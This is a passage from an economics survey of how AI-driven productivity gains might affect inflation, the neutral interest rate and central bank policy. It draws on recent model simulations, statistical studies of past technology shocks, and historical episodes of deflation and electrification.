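These results depend on people fully believing the news and on the wait lasting exactly a year. If households believed only half of it, their spending would rise by about half as much. But a longer wait would give demand more time to run ahead of supply, and optimism about AI took off in late 2022. The model also treats productivity as independent of interest rates, so, as Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan point out, it can't test whether cheap credit would speed up adoption.

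The inflation results are less dependable than the slump in growth. In statistical estimates from past decades, news of better technology often lowered inflation. Disappointment about AI would also probably come with a fall in share prices. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) shows that US households now hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s, so a crash could cut their spending by more than the last one did. That would lower inflation during the period when it stays high in the St. Louis Fed simulation.

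Neither simulation gives electricity a special role, though the build-out needs a lot of it. Lane cites a simulation by economists at the International Monetary Fund in which AI raises US electricity prices by as much as 8.6% by 2030. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the US consumer price index, so that increase would directly raise the index by about 0.2% in total over several years. Households would notice it on their bills, but it would hardly change the inflation rate.

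### AI that replaces workers

In the simulations so far, everyone who wants work eventually finds it and shares in the gains. Elfsbacka-Schmöller's main criticism of the BIS model was that AI might raise pay in some occupations and cause unemployment in others. Demand could then be so weak that central banks would struggle to raise inflation to their target. Several models from 2026 include that possibility, and they provide better arguments for lower interest rates than disinflation does.

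In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) modeled an economy with one sector that adopts AI and one that doesn't. They compared AI that makes workers better at the tasks they already do (augmentation) with AI that moves tasks from workers to machines (automation). In the model, wages can't fall in the short run and prices adjust only partly.

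Suppose law firms adopt AI and builders don't. With augmentation, lawyers finish their work faster and legal fees come down a little. The fees don't immediately fall far enough to attract the clients needed to keep every lawyer busy, so some lawyers lose their jobs. Because the central bank sets a single interest rate for both sectors, a cut that raised spending and restored the legal jobs would also increase demand for builders, who are already fully employed, and push up building prices.

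Automation makes the problem worse. Law firms need fewer people even before fees change, and they compete for a limited supply of computing equipment, which raises its price and pushes up legal fees too. When the two shocks were sized to have the same effect on output, restoring full employment took a rate cut of 1.48 percentage points after augmentation and 3.34 points after automation.

This is the clearest case so far in which AI leads the central bank to lower rates. But the bank cuts because people are out of work, and the cut raises inflation in the unaffected sector. A central bank whose inflation is already above target would find that hard to accept. Brault and colleagues also warn that supporting the old jobs with cheap credit could delay workers' move to new ones.

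In their model, low overall inflation can wrongly suggest that AI has caused no disruption. With augmentation, prices fall in the sector that uses AI and rise in the other. If the first sector is large enough, the central bank can reach full employment with overall inflation at zero or below, even though building prices are rising. With automation, prices rise in both sectors, so the overall rate is a better guide.

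The two figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The model fixes each sector's stock of equipment, which makes automation more inflationary than it would be if firms could order more computers. That assumption is sensible while chips are scarce, but less so over five years. The model also holds expected future spending, in money terms, at its pre-AI level, which leaves out much of the spending in advance that raised inflation in the St. Louis Fed simulation.

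### A smaller share for workers

Automation can also weaken demand for longer by shifting income from workers to the owners of capital. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. If AI moved 5% of national income from workers to owners, and the owners spent 40 cents of each extra dollar, consumer spending would fall by 3% of national income. If firms expect weak sales and invest less as well, the economy can fall into a slump while productivity is rising. Each firm gains by replacing its workers, but this reduces sales at other firms.

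The assumption about the rich comes from the economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, who found that it fits well with how the richest 1% of Americans save. In their work on debt, they argued that these savings finance borrowing by everyone else, which raises spending for a while but holds it down later as the borrowers repay. Low interest rates could therefore sustain demand through an AI boom only by adding to debts that would push the neutral rate even lower.

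The slump isn't inevitable. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the economy booms, and after a while workers consume more than before because total output has grown by more than their share has shrunk. But interest rates and prices follow an awkward path:

1. Firms invest heavily to automate, which raises the neutral rate.
2. Because they need less labour, full employment requires lower real wages. Wages in dollars are slow to fall, so the adjustment has to come through higher prices.
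3. Later, the investment rush ends and workers' smaller share of income holds down consumption. The neutral rate falls, possibly below zero.
4. If it falls far enough, the central bank can't cut its policy rate enough to keep everyone employed.

Inflation is therefore high at first despite rapid productivity growth, and low interest rates are justified only later. Lane describes a similar sequence in a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero. Investment surges while interest rates are high, and rates fall sharply once capital is abundant and its owners save most of the income from it. A loss of confidence could also end the surge suddenly.

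Fornaro and Wolf say they aren't predicting a slump. They recommend employment subsidies or lower labour taxes, which help with both inflation and demand by reducing firms' costs and supporting workers' incomes.

BIS economists compared four scenarios in their 2026 annual report. If AI changes little, output keeps growing 2% a year and the neutral rate doesn't change. If AI gives a bounded boost, growth is permanently higher by a constant amount and the neutral rate rises. The report notes that such a boost hasn't happened since the Industrial Revolution. If AI can improve itself without human help, growth keeps accelerating, the neutral rate rises and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the "demand bottleneck" scenario, growth and the neutral rate rise at first, but then displaced workers buy less, further automation stops being profitable, and both fall below where they would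 have been without AI. According to the BIS, medium-term inflation pressure moves in the same direction as the neutral rate.

The assumptions and results of the main simulations compare as follows.

| Simulation | What AI does | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues, unexpected gains | Raises TFP growth in all industries for ten years | Falls, then rises | Policy rate falls, then ends above its starting level |
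| Aldasoro and colleagues, expected gains | The same | Rises at once | Policy rate rises at once |
| St. Louis Fed | Promises higher TFP in a year's time | Rises, then falls if the gains arrive | Policy rate rises, then falls if the gains arrive |
| Brault and colleagues, augmentation | Helps workers in one sector | Depends on the size of that sector | Full employment needs a cut of 1.48 points |
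| Brault and colleagues, automation | Replaces workers in one sector | Rises when the central bank cuts | Full employment needs a cut of 3.34 points |
| Fornaro and Wolf, full employment | Replaces workers and lowers their share of income | Rises at first | Neutral rate rises, then falls, possibly below zero |

None of these simulations combines lasting disinflation, a lasting fall in interest rates and good outcomes for workers, which is roughly what Warsh promised in 2025. The disinflation in the BIS model is temporary, and the lower rates in the other models come with job losses or a smaller share of income going to workers.

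In support of their weak-demand model, Fornaro and Wolf cite Cho and Williams (2026), who found that the labour share and the neutral rate have tended to move together, as the model implies. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas works through several models of this kind and concludes that the conditions for AI to shrink the economy are probably too extreme to occur, but still thinks displacement could hold growth near the low end of current forecasts. Demand could also be supported by the shares many workers own through their pensions and by governments taxing profits and spending the money. A somewhat lower neutral rate seems more plausible than a slump.

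### Baumol's effect

Even without a shortage of demand, rapid progress in some kinds of work may do little for overall growth. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and employment. A barber today cuts hair about as fast as one did a century ago but has to earn enough not to leave for another job, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

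A hypothetical economy spends half its income on work that AI can do, such as accounting and software, and half on work it can't yet do, such as nursing and construction. Productivity grows 20% a year in the first half and 1% in the second. People want the two in fixed proportions, since cheaper accounting doesn't reduce anyone's need for a nurse. Pay rises equally in both, and the central bank keeps overall inflation at 2%.

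| | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on the fast half, at year's end | 46% | 15% | 3% |
| Growth of total output | 9.7% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Change in prices in the fast half | −6.8% | −11.7% | −13.6% |
| Change in prices in the slow half | +10.8% | +4.9% | +2.6% |

The numbers are deliberately extreme, but milder ones produce the same pattern. Growth falls from nearly 10% to under 2% even though technology in the fast half never slows down. By the twentieth year, accounting and software are almost free, and nearly all spending goes to nursing and construction. Price increases in nursing and construction then determine the inflation rate, and AI has little remaining effect on it.

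Relative prices change a lot in this example, even though inflation stays at 2%. In the first year alone, nursing and building work become about 19% more expensive relative to accounting.

Baumol's effect implies that the neutral rate rises early in the boom and gradually falls back as growth slows. A central bank that assumed the first year's growth was permanent would keep its rate too high in the second decade.

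Economists who study AI make a similar argument about tasks within a job. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. When tasks depend on one another, the slowest task limits total output, and growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti built a model on this principle and calibrated it to 70 years of US automation.

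In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey considers that model's approach very reasonable as an account of past growth, but he has two objections to using it for forecasts. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas real firms would direct their research at whichever task was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. The model may also give too little weight to AI that improves AI. Targeted research would make a large difference in the example above. If it raised productivity growth in the slow half from 1% to 5% a year, total output would still be growing about 6% in the twentieth year.

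Baumol's effect is a strong reason to expect the gains to take time, but a weaker reason to think they must stay small. The effect depends on some important work staying hard to automate, and it is unclear how long that will last.

### Growth near 10% a year

Forecasts of AI's effect vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Ordinary monetary policy could cope with that. At the other extreme, some scenarios have the economy growing around 10% a year, which doubles its size about every seven years.

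In the standard formula for the neutral rate, impatience of 0.5%, consumption growth of 10% a year and a coefficient of one on that growth imply a neutral real rate of 10.5%. Adding 2% inflation gives a neutral policy rate of 12.5%. With a coefficient of two, the neutral policy rate would be 22.5%.

But the formula assumes that people are sure of the growth and share in it equally. Suppose instead that each household has an even chance of consuming 40% more next year or 20% less, depending on how AI affects its job and investments. Average growth is still 10%. A household with the same impatience and the same coefficient of one would save more in case its consumption fell, and the neutral rate would be about 2.3%, close to what the formula gives for ordinary growth. If the odds were slightly worse, the rate would be negative.

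This is one reason researchers who model very fast growth disagree. *Brief #13* from the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies AI's economic effects, summarises a model in which households save heavily because they are unsure whether a boom will come, and interest rates rise only moderately. It contrasts this model with a 2026 paper by Chow and co-authors, in which AI has a large effect on interest rates. The return on investment would counteract household caution, since firms that could double their output by buying more computers would be willing to borrow at very high rates. Most economists would probably expect the neutral rate to rise in such a boom, but the formula's figure is closer to an upper range than to a forecast.

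Inflation would again depend on how quickly pay caught up, but pay would have much further to go than in a milder boom. With productivity growing 10% a year and steady profit margins, pay would have to rise about 12% a year to keep inflation at 2%. As long as pay rose only 4% a year, prices would fall 6% a year.

Under Taylor's rule, the policy rate might have to change sharply. With a neutral rate of 10.5%, prices falling 6% a year and no output gap, the rule gives a policy rate of 0.5%. Once pay had caught up and inflation was back at 2%, it would give 12.5%. A central bank that had come to see 0.5% as normal and kept its rate there would then have it 12 percentage points too low.

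## Statistical studies of past technology shocks

The simulations disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how people respond when technology improves, or when they expect it to. Economists can check the simulations against past data. Technology has advanced unevenly since the 1940s, so they can look at how prices and interest rates changed after it sped up.

It is hard to tell when technology has improved, because measured productivity also rises when demand is high. Suppose six waiters who normally serve 100 customers a night serve 120 during a festival. Output per hour rises 20% with no change in technology, and the owner may well raise prices too. Comparing productivity with prices in that restaurant would wrongly suggest that productivity gains cause inflation. National data have the same problem. *News Shocks and Business Cycles* (Barsky and Sims, 2011) reports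 a correlation of about 0.8 between the ups and downs of output and those of ordinary total factor productivity (TFP), but only about 0.4 when TFP is corrected for how hard firms work their staff and machines.

### Looking for permanent gains

Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, made use of the fact that festivals end. Extra demand can raise output per hour for a year or two, but he assumed that only better technology can raise it permanently. His method has four steps:

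1. Estimate equations that predict productivity and hours worked from their values in recent quarters. Economists call such a set of equations a vector autoregression (VAR).
2. Collect the surprises, meaning the part of each quarter's figures that the equations failed to predict.
3. Split the surprises into two components, so that only one of them has a permanent effect on output per hour. That component is the technology shock.
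4. Use the equations to trace what usually happens after such a shock.

In US data from 1948 to 1994, hours worked fell persistently after technology improved. Galí found much the same in most of the G7 countries. The fall suggests that customers weren't buying everything firms could now produce. In the New Keynesian model, better technology lowers inflation through this shortfall in demand.

Jordi Galí, David López-Salido and Javier Vallés extended the method to inflation and interest rates in *Technology Shocks and Monetary Policy* (2003). They compared the years before Paul Volcker became Fed chair in 1979 with the Volcker and Greenspan years. In the earlier period, the Fed kept output too stable after technology shocks and let inflation move more than it needed to. In the later period, the Fed came close to the best policy in a standard model with sticky prices, which is to let output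 rise along with potential output and keep inflation roughly steady. The amount of disinflation after a technology shock therefore depends partly on the Fed, and there may be little if the Fed recognises the shock and responds well.

Galí's key assumption may be wrong. A lasting cut in taxes on capital, for example, could lead firms to install more equipment and permanently raise output per hour, and his method would count that increase as technology. The results also depend on how hours are measured. When Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson used the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate, they found that hours rose after technology improved. John Fernald replied that slow changes, such as the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s, had distorted their estimate, and that hours fell once he allowed for them. In *Is the Technology-Driven Real Business Cycle Hypothesis Dead?*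 (2001), Francis and Ramey tested whether Galí's shocks could plausibly be technology, and their later work supported his conclusion.

### Correcting for effort

In *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004) avoided the assumption about the long run by measuring technology separately in each industry. They used annual data from 1949 to 1996 on the 29 industries that make up the private US economy outside farming and mining.

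1. For each industry, they compared the growth of output with the growth of labour, capital, energy and materials.
2. They used changes in hours per worker to estimate changes in effort that nobody records. A factory short of capacity will usually lengthen its shifts, push its workers harder and run its machines into the evening all at once, so the length of the working week is a clue to the rest.
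3. To keep technology itself from distorting these estimates, they relied on changes in activity that followed oil price increases, military spending and Fed decisions.
4. They treated the growth left over as technology and added it up across industries.

The resulting series has 55% of the variance of ordinary TFP, so nearly half of the apparent variation in technology came from other sources. When this corrected measure rose 1%, the price level fell by about 0.5% in the same year and by about 1% in total, mostly within two years. Dollar wages hardly changed, which fits the account in which pay responds slowly and firms pass lower unit labour costs on to customers. The federal funds rate fell and stayed below normal for an extended period, and the real interest rate fell modestly. Hours worked and business investment dropped sharply in the first year and then recovered.

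Basu and colleagues prefer sticky prices as the explanation, and they cite direct evidence for it. Marchetti and Nucci applied the same method to Italian firms, using data on how often each firm changed its prices. They found that technology improvements reduced the use of labour and other inputs only at firms with sticky prices.

An improvement in technology lowered prices roughly one for one, and lower interest rates followed. This is the best statistical evidence for Warsh's claim. But inflation was lower for only two years, by about half a percentage point each year. The improvements were also surprises. Technology growth in one year barely predicted growth in the next, so people had little reason to spend in anticipation of further gains, whereas many people are now spending in anticipation of gains from AI.

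### When people hear the news first

To study anticipated gains, economists look for news shocks, which are changes in expected future productivity that come before productivity itself changes. Share prices, consumer confidence and household spending help predict future total factor productivity (TFP), while past TFP is of little use. If these measures jump while TFP stays the same, and TFP then climbs for several years, people had probably learned something about technology.

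Barsky and Sims applied this idea to US data from 1960 to 2007. Their equations included TFP corrected for effort, consumption, output, hours, share prices, consumer confidence and inflation. They defined the news shock as the combination of surprises that was unrelated to current TFP but best explained TFP over the next ten years. To test the method, they ran a smaller version on 2,000 artificial data sets from a model in which they knew the true news shocks. The median correlation between the true shocks and their estimates was 0.81.

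Inflation fell significantly when good news about future technology arrived. Share prices, confidence and consumption rose, while output, hours worked and investment fell at first. Barsky and Sims explain this pattern with a standard theory in which people who expect to be richer want more leisure as well as more goods, so they work less before the new technology arrives.

Barsky, Basu and Lee (2014), in *Whither News Shocks?*, used a simpler definition. Their news shock is the change in the best forecast of TFP five years ahead, after removing the part due to current TFP. The fall in inflation was among the most consistent results across the versions of the equations they tried. The table compares their main estimates for a typical piece of good news with those for a surprise 1% improvement.

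| | Surprise improvement (Basu and colleagues) | Good news (Barsky and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1% higher at once | 0.2% higher after three quarters, 0.4% after five years |
| Prices | 0.5% lower in the first year, about 1% lower in the end | Inflation more than 0.25 points lower at once, 0.5 points lower after a year |
| Short-term interest rate | Falls | Falls |
| Real interest rate | Falls modestly | Rises |
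| Hours worked | Fall, then recover | Fall slightly, then rise |

The estimates contradict the St. Louis Fed and BIS simulations in which good news raises inflation. *News Shocks, Business Cycles, and the Disinflation Puzzle* notes that economists have found the empirical result puzzling in light of the standard New Keynesian model.

Real interest rates are less puzzling. They rise only when people expect further growth, which fits the formula for the neutral rate. After good news, the short-term rate falls, but expected inflation falls further, so the real rate rises. For instance, if expected inflation fell from 2.5% to 2% and the Fed cut its policy rate from 4% to 3.75%, the real rate would rise from 1.5% to 1.75%. People who expect AI to lower policy rates and people who expect it to raise real rates could both cite this evidence.

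The estimated effect on inflation is surprisingly large. A year after the news, consumer prices are at least 0.5% lower than they would have been, although TFP is only about 0.2% higher. Even after five years, TFP is only 0.4% higher. Oil may account for some of this. Technology news and inflation were especially closely linked in the 1970s and early 1980s, when oil prices soared and productivity growth slowed. An oil shock that raised inflation at once and hurt TFP later would look like bad news about technology. Barsky and Sims acknowledge that their method can't separate news from other shocks that affect TFP only after a delay. But the link with inflation also held in the 1990s and 2000s, so oil probably isn't the whole explanation.

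### Inflation during stock-market booms

*Monetary Policy and Stock Market Booms* (Christiano, Ilut and colleagues, 2010) provides a longer but cruder record. It examines 18 US stock market booms over two centuries, leaving out the Civil War and the world wars, and finds that inflation in every boom was below its average outside booms. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, consumer prices fell 2.5% a year during booms and rose 0.7% a year at other times. In the later booms, inflation averaged about half its rate in other periods.

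These figures are weaker evidence about technology than the news-shock estimates. Share prices rise for many reasons, including falling interest rates. Each boom in the data also starts when share prices are at a low, often when the economy has spare capacity, and inflation tends to be low in a recovery even without new technology. The boom that peaked in 1937, for example, began in the depths of the Great Depression. Christiano and colleagues also chose the early episodes informally. They found the 19th-century panics by typing "panic of 18" into Google and taking its suggestions, then looked for the boom before each one.

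In their model, news of a cost-saving technology raises the neutral interest rate but lowers inflation. A central bank that reacts mainly to inflation therefore cuts its rate, and this loose policy causes most of the excessive boom that follows. So they don't regard low inflation in a boom as a reason for low interest rates.

Christiano and colleagues' most striking example is Japan in the 1980s, when inflation slowed as share prices soared and the Bank of Japan cut its interest rate by about three percentage points. They calculate that the bank would have cut the rate by another two points if it had followed a standard rule based on inflation and the output gap. They suggest that central banks should also respond to credit growth, which was about twice as fast in booms as at other times.

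Barsky and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about US policy. In their model, the Fed responds to good news by keeping the real rate somewhat too high, which adds to the disinflation and helps explain why hours and investment fall at first. The disagreement is about whether good news sets off a boom immediately. If it does, low inflation is misleading and the Fed should raise the real rate sharply. If output instead falls short of potential, the Fed can ease somewhat.

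The Fed's behaviour has also changed. Francesco Zanetti (2021) and his co-authors found that short and long US interest rates generally rose after good technology news before the 1980s and generally fell after it in later decades. They attribute the earlier rise to a Fed trying to control inflation, and describe its later stance as neutral or accommodative. An average over the whole period therefore combines two different policies, and we can't infer from either what the Fed would do if inflation were already above its target.

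### Why the estimates and the simulations disagree

Part of the answer is that when a firm can't change its price very often, it has to consider future costs as well as current ones. Suppose a firm sets its price for the year and expects each unit to cost $10 for the first six months and $9.60 for the next six. Its average cost is $9.80, so it may cut its price by 2% today, before its costs fall. But if excitement about the new technology increases demand and raises the first six months' cost to $10.40, the average is $10 again and the price doesn't change. A larger increase in demand would raise the price.

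Firms in the St. Louis Fed and BIS simulations face the same choice, and the early rise in demand outweighs the expected saving. The reverse happens in the model of Christiano and colleagues. They show that even in a simple version of that model, either effect can be larger, depending on the parameter values.

Slow wage growth also matters here, because firms would have no savings to anticipate if wages kept pace with productivity. Barsky and colleagues found that real wages lagged well behind productivity after good news.

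Buyers who expect better technology to make goods cheaper may also postpone purchases, especially of equipment. A company might put off buying an AI system this year because it expects next year's to cost less. In a version of Barsky, Basu and Lee's model with sticky prices but flexible wages, this waiting was enough to keep inflation below normal for about three years. They then added slow-moving wages to match the later rise in hours and investment, but inflation in the model still generally fell by less than in the data.

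Another explanation, and an important one for AI, is the delay between the news and the productivity gains. In the estimates of Barsky and colleagues, TFP starts to rise one or two quarters after the news, so demand has little time to outgrow supply. In the St. Louis Fed simulation, the gains come a full year after the news. Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier, who revived the study of news shocks in the 2000s, identified news mainly from share prices. They found that TFP took three to four years to rise above its starting level, and that the economy boomed in the meantime. Barsky and Sims doubt that this was technology news, because Beaudry and Portier's method leaves about a third of the variation in TFP over the length of a business cycle unexplained, compared with less than 5% for their own method.

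The data on TFP are a further source of doubt. Barsky and colleagues estimate that a surprise rise in current TFP tends to raise inflation, whereas Basu and colleagues found that it lowered prices. Susanto Basu and John Fernald worked on the corrections to the data in both cases, but the quarterly series can't include all the adjustments that were possible with annual data. Barsky and colleagues suspect that the quarterly series still counts some busy periods as technological progress. They argue that this doesn't affect their news shocks much, because firms can't keep working people ever harder for five years. That is reasonable, but it makes their results depend heavily on the five-year forecast.

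### How far the estimates apply to AI

The typical news shock in these studies raises TFP by about 0.4% over five years. An AI boom that added half a percentage point a year, the median estimate in the BIS's survey of forecasts, would raise it by 2.5% over the same period, about six times as much. In a VAR, effects are proportional to the shock, so the predicted fall in inflation would be more than 1.5 percentage points immediately and about 3 points after a year. Few economists would take that prediction literally, because the equations describe small changes around ordinary growth and the data don't show whether they hold for a change this large.

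Investment has also responded differently to AI than to past good news about technology. In the estimates, investment usually fell when the news arrived, which would have helped to hold inflation down, but AI has brought an investment boom. People have also already waited years for most of the hoped-for gains, so the delay looks more like the one Beaudry and Portier found. Both differences make inflation less likely to fall when news about AI arrives than the averages suggest.

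The evidence specific to AI is mixed on interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch found that estimates of the neutral rate fell around AI model releases. This is hard to reconcile with Barsky, Basu and Lee's finding that real rates rose after good news, although it resembles the fall in interest rates that Zanetti and his co-authors found after 1980. The measures differ, and a few days around each release may capture only a small part of what investors have learned about AI.

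Finally, the method identifies news from changes in expectations that TFP later confirmed, at least on average, so it provides little evidence about mistaken optimism. If the expected gains from AI don't arrive, the fall in inflation after past good news will be a poor guide to what happens next.

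## The historical record before 1940: falling prices and the electrification boom

The data behind those estimates begin in the late 1940s, and US prices have rarely fallen for more than a year since then. Before 1940, prices often fell for years at a time, sometimes while technology was improving quickly. In the late nineteenth century, output grew faster than the money supply, and prices fell for more than two decades. In the 1920s, factories became much more productive while consumer prices stayed nearly level.

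### Falling prices from 1873 to 1896

British wholesale prices fell by about a third between 1873 and 1896, or about 1.7% a year. US consumer prices fell by a similar proportion, according to the usual historical estimates. Many people at the time called these years the Great Depression, yet the US economy more than doubled and Britain's grew by roughly half. There were severe recessions, especially in the early 1890s, so Selgin (1997) slightly overstates the case in *Less Than Zero* when he argues that only the price level was depressed.

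*Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish, 2004) calls a deflation good when supply grows faster than demand, for example because technology improves, and bad when demand falls. A steel mill with a better furnace has lower costs, so it can win customers by charging less. But when money is short and sales drop everywhere, firms' costs have not yet fallen. Each firm waits for the others to cut prices and wages first, and lays off workers in the meantime.

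### Productivity or gold

Under the gold standard, a country promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, so the amount of gold limited the amount of money. World gold production hardly grew between 1870 and 1890. If output grows 3% a year and money only 1.5%, prices have to fall about 1.5% a year, unless people spend their money faster. Either slower output growth or more gold would have prevented the deflation.

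To separate the two causes, Bordo and colleagues estimated a vector autoregression for the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913, using output, prices and the money supply. They assumed that only money shocks, not better technology, could permanently change a country's prices. If better technology made American steel cheaper, for example, foreigners would buy more of it and pay in gold, and the extra gold would raise US prices back to their original level.

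Under that assumption, money shocks explain nearly all the movement in prices, and supply shocks explain most of the movement in output. The shortage of money before 1896 lowered prices but did little harm to output. Bordo and colleagues suggest this was because output then didn't respond much to changes in demand.

These results probably understate productivity's role. Gold couldn't flow into every country at once, so if the United States, Britain and Germany improved their technology together, their combined output would outgrow the world's gold and prices would fall everywhere. The method would count this as a money shock because the effect on prices lasted. Supply shocks in the three countries did tend to coincide. The estimates for the deflationary years also use only 14 observations per country.

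Prices rose for most of the two decades after 1896, even though output growth sped up slightly in the United States and Britain. Miners had found gold in South Africa and elsewhere, and by 1913 world gold production was about four times its 1890 level. Growth had also been rapid during the earlier deflation, but gold was scarce then.

Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish added France to their analysis in *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold* (2010). They found that money had no lasting effect on output in any of the three European countries, whereas their 2004 estimates had shown a small lasting effect in Britain. The United States had both good and bad deflation.

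Interest rates fell slightly in these years. The British government's long-term borrowing cost went from a little over 3% to about 2.5%. With wholesale prices falling 1.7% a year, its lenders earned a real return of more than 4%. They may not have expected so much deflation when they lent, so this return is only a rough guide to the neutral rate.

Even good deflation was unpopular. US farmers believed that crop prices were falling faster than the prices of what they bought. Bordo and colleagues cite a comparison by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who wrote the standard history of US money. In the 1870s, the money supply grew faster than the workforce, so dollar wages rose even though prices were falling. In the 1880s, it grew more slowly than the workforce, dollar wages fell, and labour unrest increased. A worker whose pay falls 1% while prices fall 2% is better off, but many workers did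 not feel better off.

### Whether deflation harms growth

In 2004, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe tested the link between deflation and depression, using data on 17 countries that in some cases went back to 1820. They divided each country's history into five-year periods and called a period a depression if output shrank on average. They found 73 periods of deflation outside 1929–34, and output grew in 65 of them, according to Mises Daily's *Deflation and Depression*. In 1929–34, prices fell in all 16 countries with data, and eight of them had a depression.

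Atkeson and Kehoe warned that they hadn't controlled for any other factors. Five-year averages can also hide a short slump. For instance, the US depression that began in 1920 falls in the same five-year period as the recovery that followed.

*The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015) uses annual data on up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013, with 663 country-years of deflation and 3,024 of inflation. The table shows average growth in output per person.

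| Period | Growth in deflation years | Growth in inflation years |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–28 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 1929–38 | −0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Whole sample | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the difference in the whole sample comes from the 1930s. Falls in property and share prices did more damage than falls in consumer prices. Total growth in the five years after a peak in either property or share prices was about 10 percentage points lower than in the five years before. Once Borio and colleagues allowed for these falls, they found no significant link between lasting consumer price deflation and slower growth, even between the wars.

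Other economists have found deflation more harmful. *Is deflation costly after all?* (2020) points out that nineteenth-century price data contain many errors. If a faulty index puts some inflation years among the deflation years, the two groups will look more alike than they were. After correcting for this, the paper finds that US industrial production grew 4.5 to 7.6 percentage points more slowly in deflations, compared with about 2 points in the uncorrected data. Benhabib (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, allowed for the possibility that high inflation also harms growth, which can hide the harm from deflation in a simple average. From deflation up to moderate inflation, higher inflation went with higher growth.

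A slump also lowers prices, so slow growth during deflation doesn't prove that deflation slowed growth. These averages also don't separate good deflation from bad. They are reasonable evidence that an economy can grow while prices fall, but they can't show that a particular deflation will be harmless.

The 1930s are the main reason people fear deflation. Between 1929 and 1933, US consumer prices fell by almost a quarter and output by almost a third, while unemployment rose from 3% to 25%. The economist Irving Fisher blamed the way falling prices interacted with debt. To repay a $1,000 debt, a farmer had to sell 1,000 bushels of wheat at $1 a bushel, but about 1,333 if the price fell to 75 cents.

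Borio and colleagues found little sign that debt made consumer price deflation more harmful. They estimate that three years of 1% deflation would add about $1.1 trillion to the real value of US debt, whereas falling house and share prices in the 2008 crisis cost their owners about $20 trillion. But their test is weak for the case Fisher had in mind. Excluding data from the world wars left only five interwar deflations, too few to test separately, so they relied on the full sample.

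Across 15 countries in the same years, consumer prices fell by a median of about 18%, close to the US figure, but output fell by a median of only about 7%. Something besides falling prices must have made the US slump so deep, most likely collapsing share prices and failing banks. For AI, a crash in share prices is therefore a greater danger than cheaper services.

### Electrification's slow spread

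In a 1990 essay, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which had not yet done much for productivity, with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920.

Early adopters of electric motors gained little because they kept the old factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left the rest in place. They saved more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners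 would tear down a working factory for this, so electrification followed a slow version of the productivity J-curve, with much of the change coming only as old plants wore out.

In the 1920s, total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by about 5% a year, after hardly growing in the previous decade. David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. The gains came some forty years after the first power stations. AI will probably take less time, since firms can use it without putting up new buildings, but they still have to reorganise their work. If the main gains take even ten years, they will come too late to affect the interest rate the Fed should set in 2026.

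### Whether stable prices hid loose money

After a sharp fall in 1920–21, US consumer prices rose only about 2% in total between 1922 and 1929. Productivity growth helped to keep inflation low, as Warsh's argument would predict. The evidence on interest rates supports his argument less, because real rates were not low during the electrification boom. For most of the decade, the New York Fed charged banks between 3% and 5% for loans. Inflation was near zero, so the real rate was about the same, whereas the Fed's real policy rate in late 2026 was below 2%. The comparison is rough because the Fed worked differently under the gold standard.

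Some economists nevertheless think money was too loose in the 1920s. Suppose a radio costs $50 to make and sells for $55, and better machinery then lowers the cost to $45. If competition brings the price down to $50, the maker's profit stays at $5. If the Fed supplies enough money to keep prices level, the radio still sells for $55 and the profit doubles to $10 until wages catch up. Investors may assume the higher profits are permanent, bid up share prices and borrow to buy more shares. Selgin calls this a "relative" inflation because he thinks prices should have fallen, but they held steady.

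Share prices rose about sixfold between 1921 and 1929, and debt grew quickly. Critics of the Fed also point to its 1927 rate cut from 4% to 3.5%, made partly to help Britain stay on the gold standard. In 2003 work cited by Borio and colleagues, Barry Eichengreen and Kris Mitchener described the Great Depression as a credit boom gone wrong.

Friedman and Schwartz, and later the economist Allan Meltzer, blamed the Depression on tight money instead. The Fed raised its rate to 5% in 1928 and 6% in 1929 to restrain the stock market, and after the crash it let banks fail and the money supply shrink. If they are right, the boom didn't have to end in a depression.

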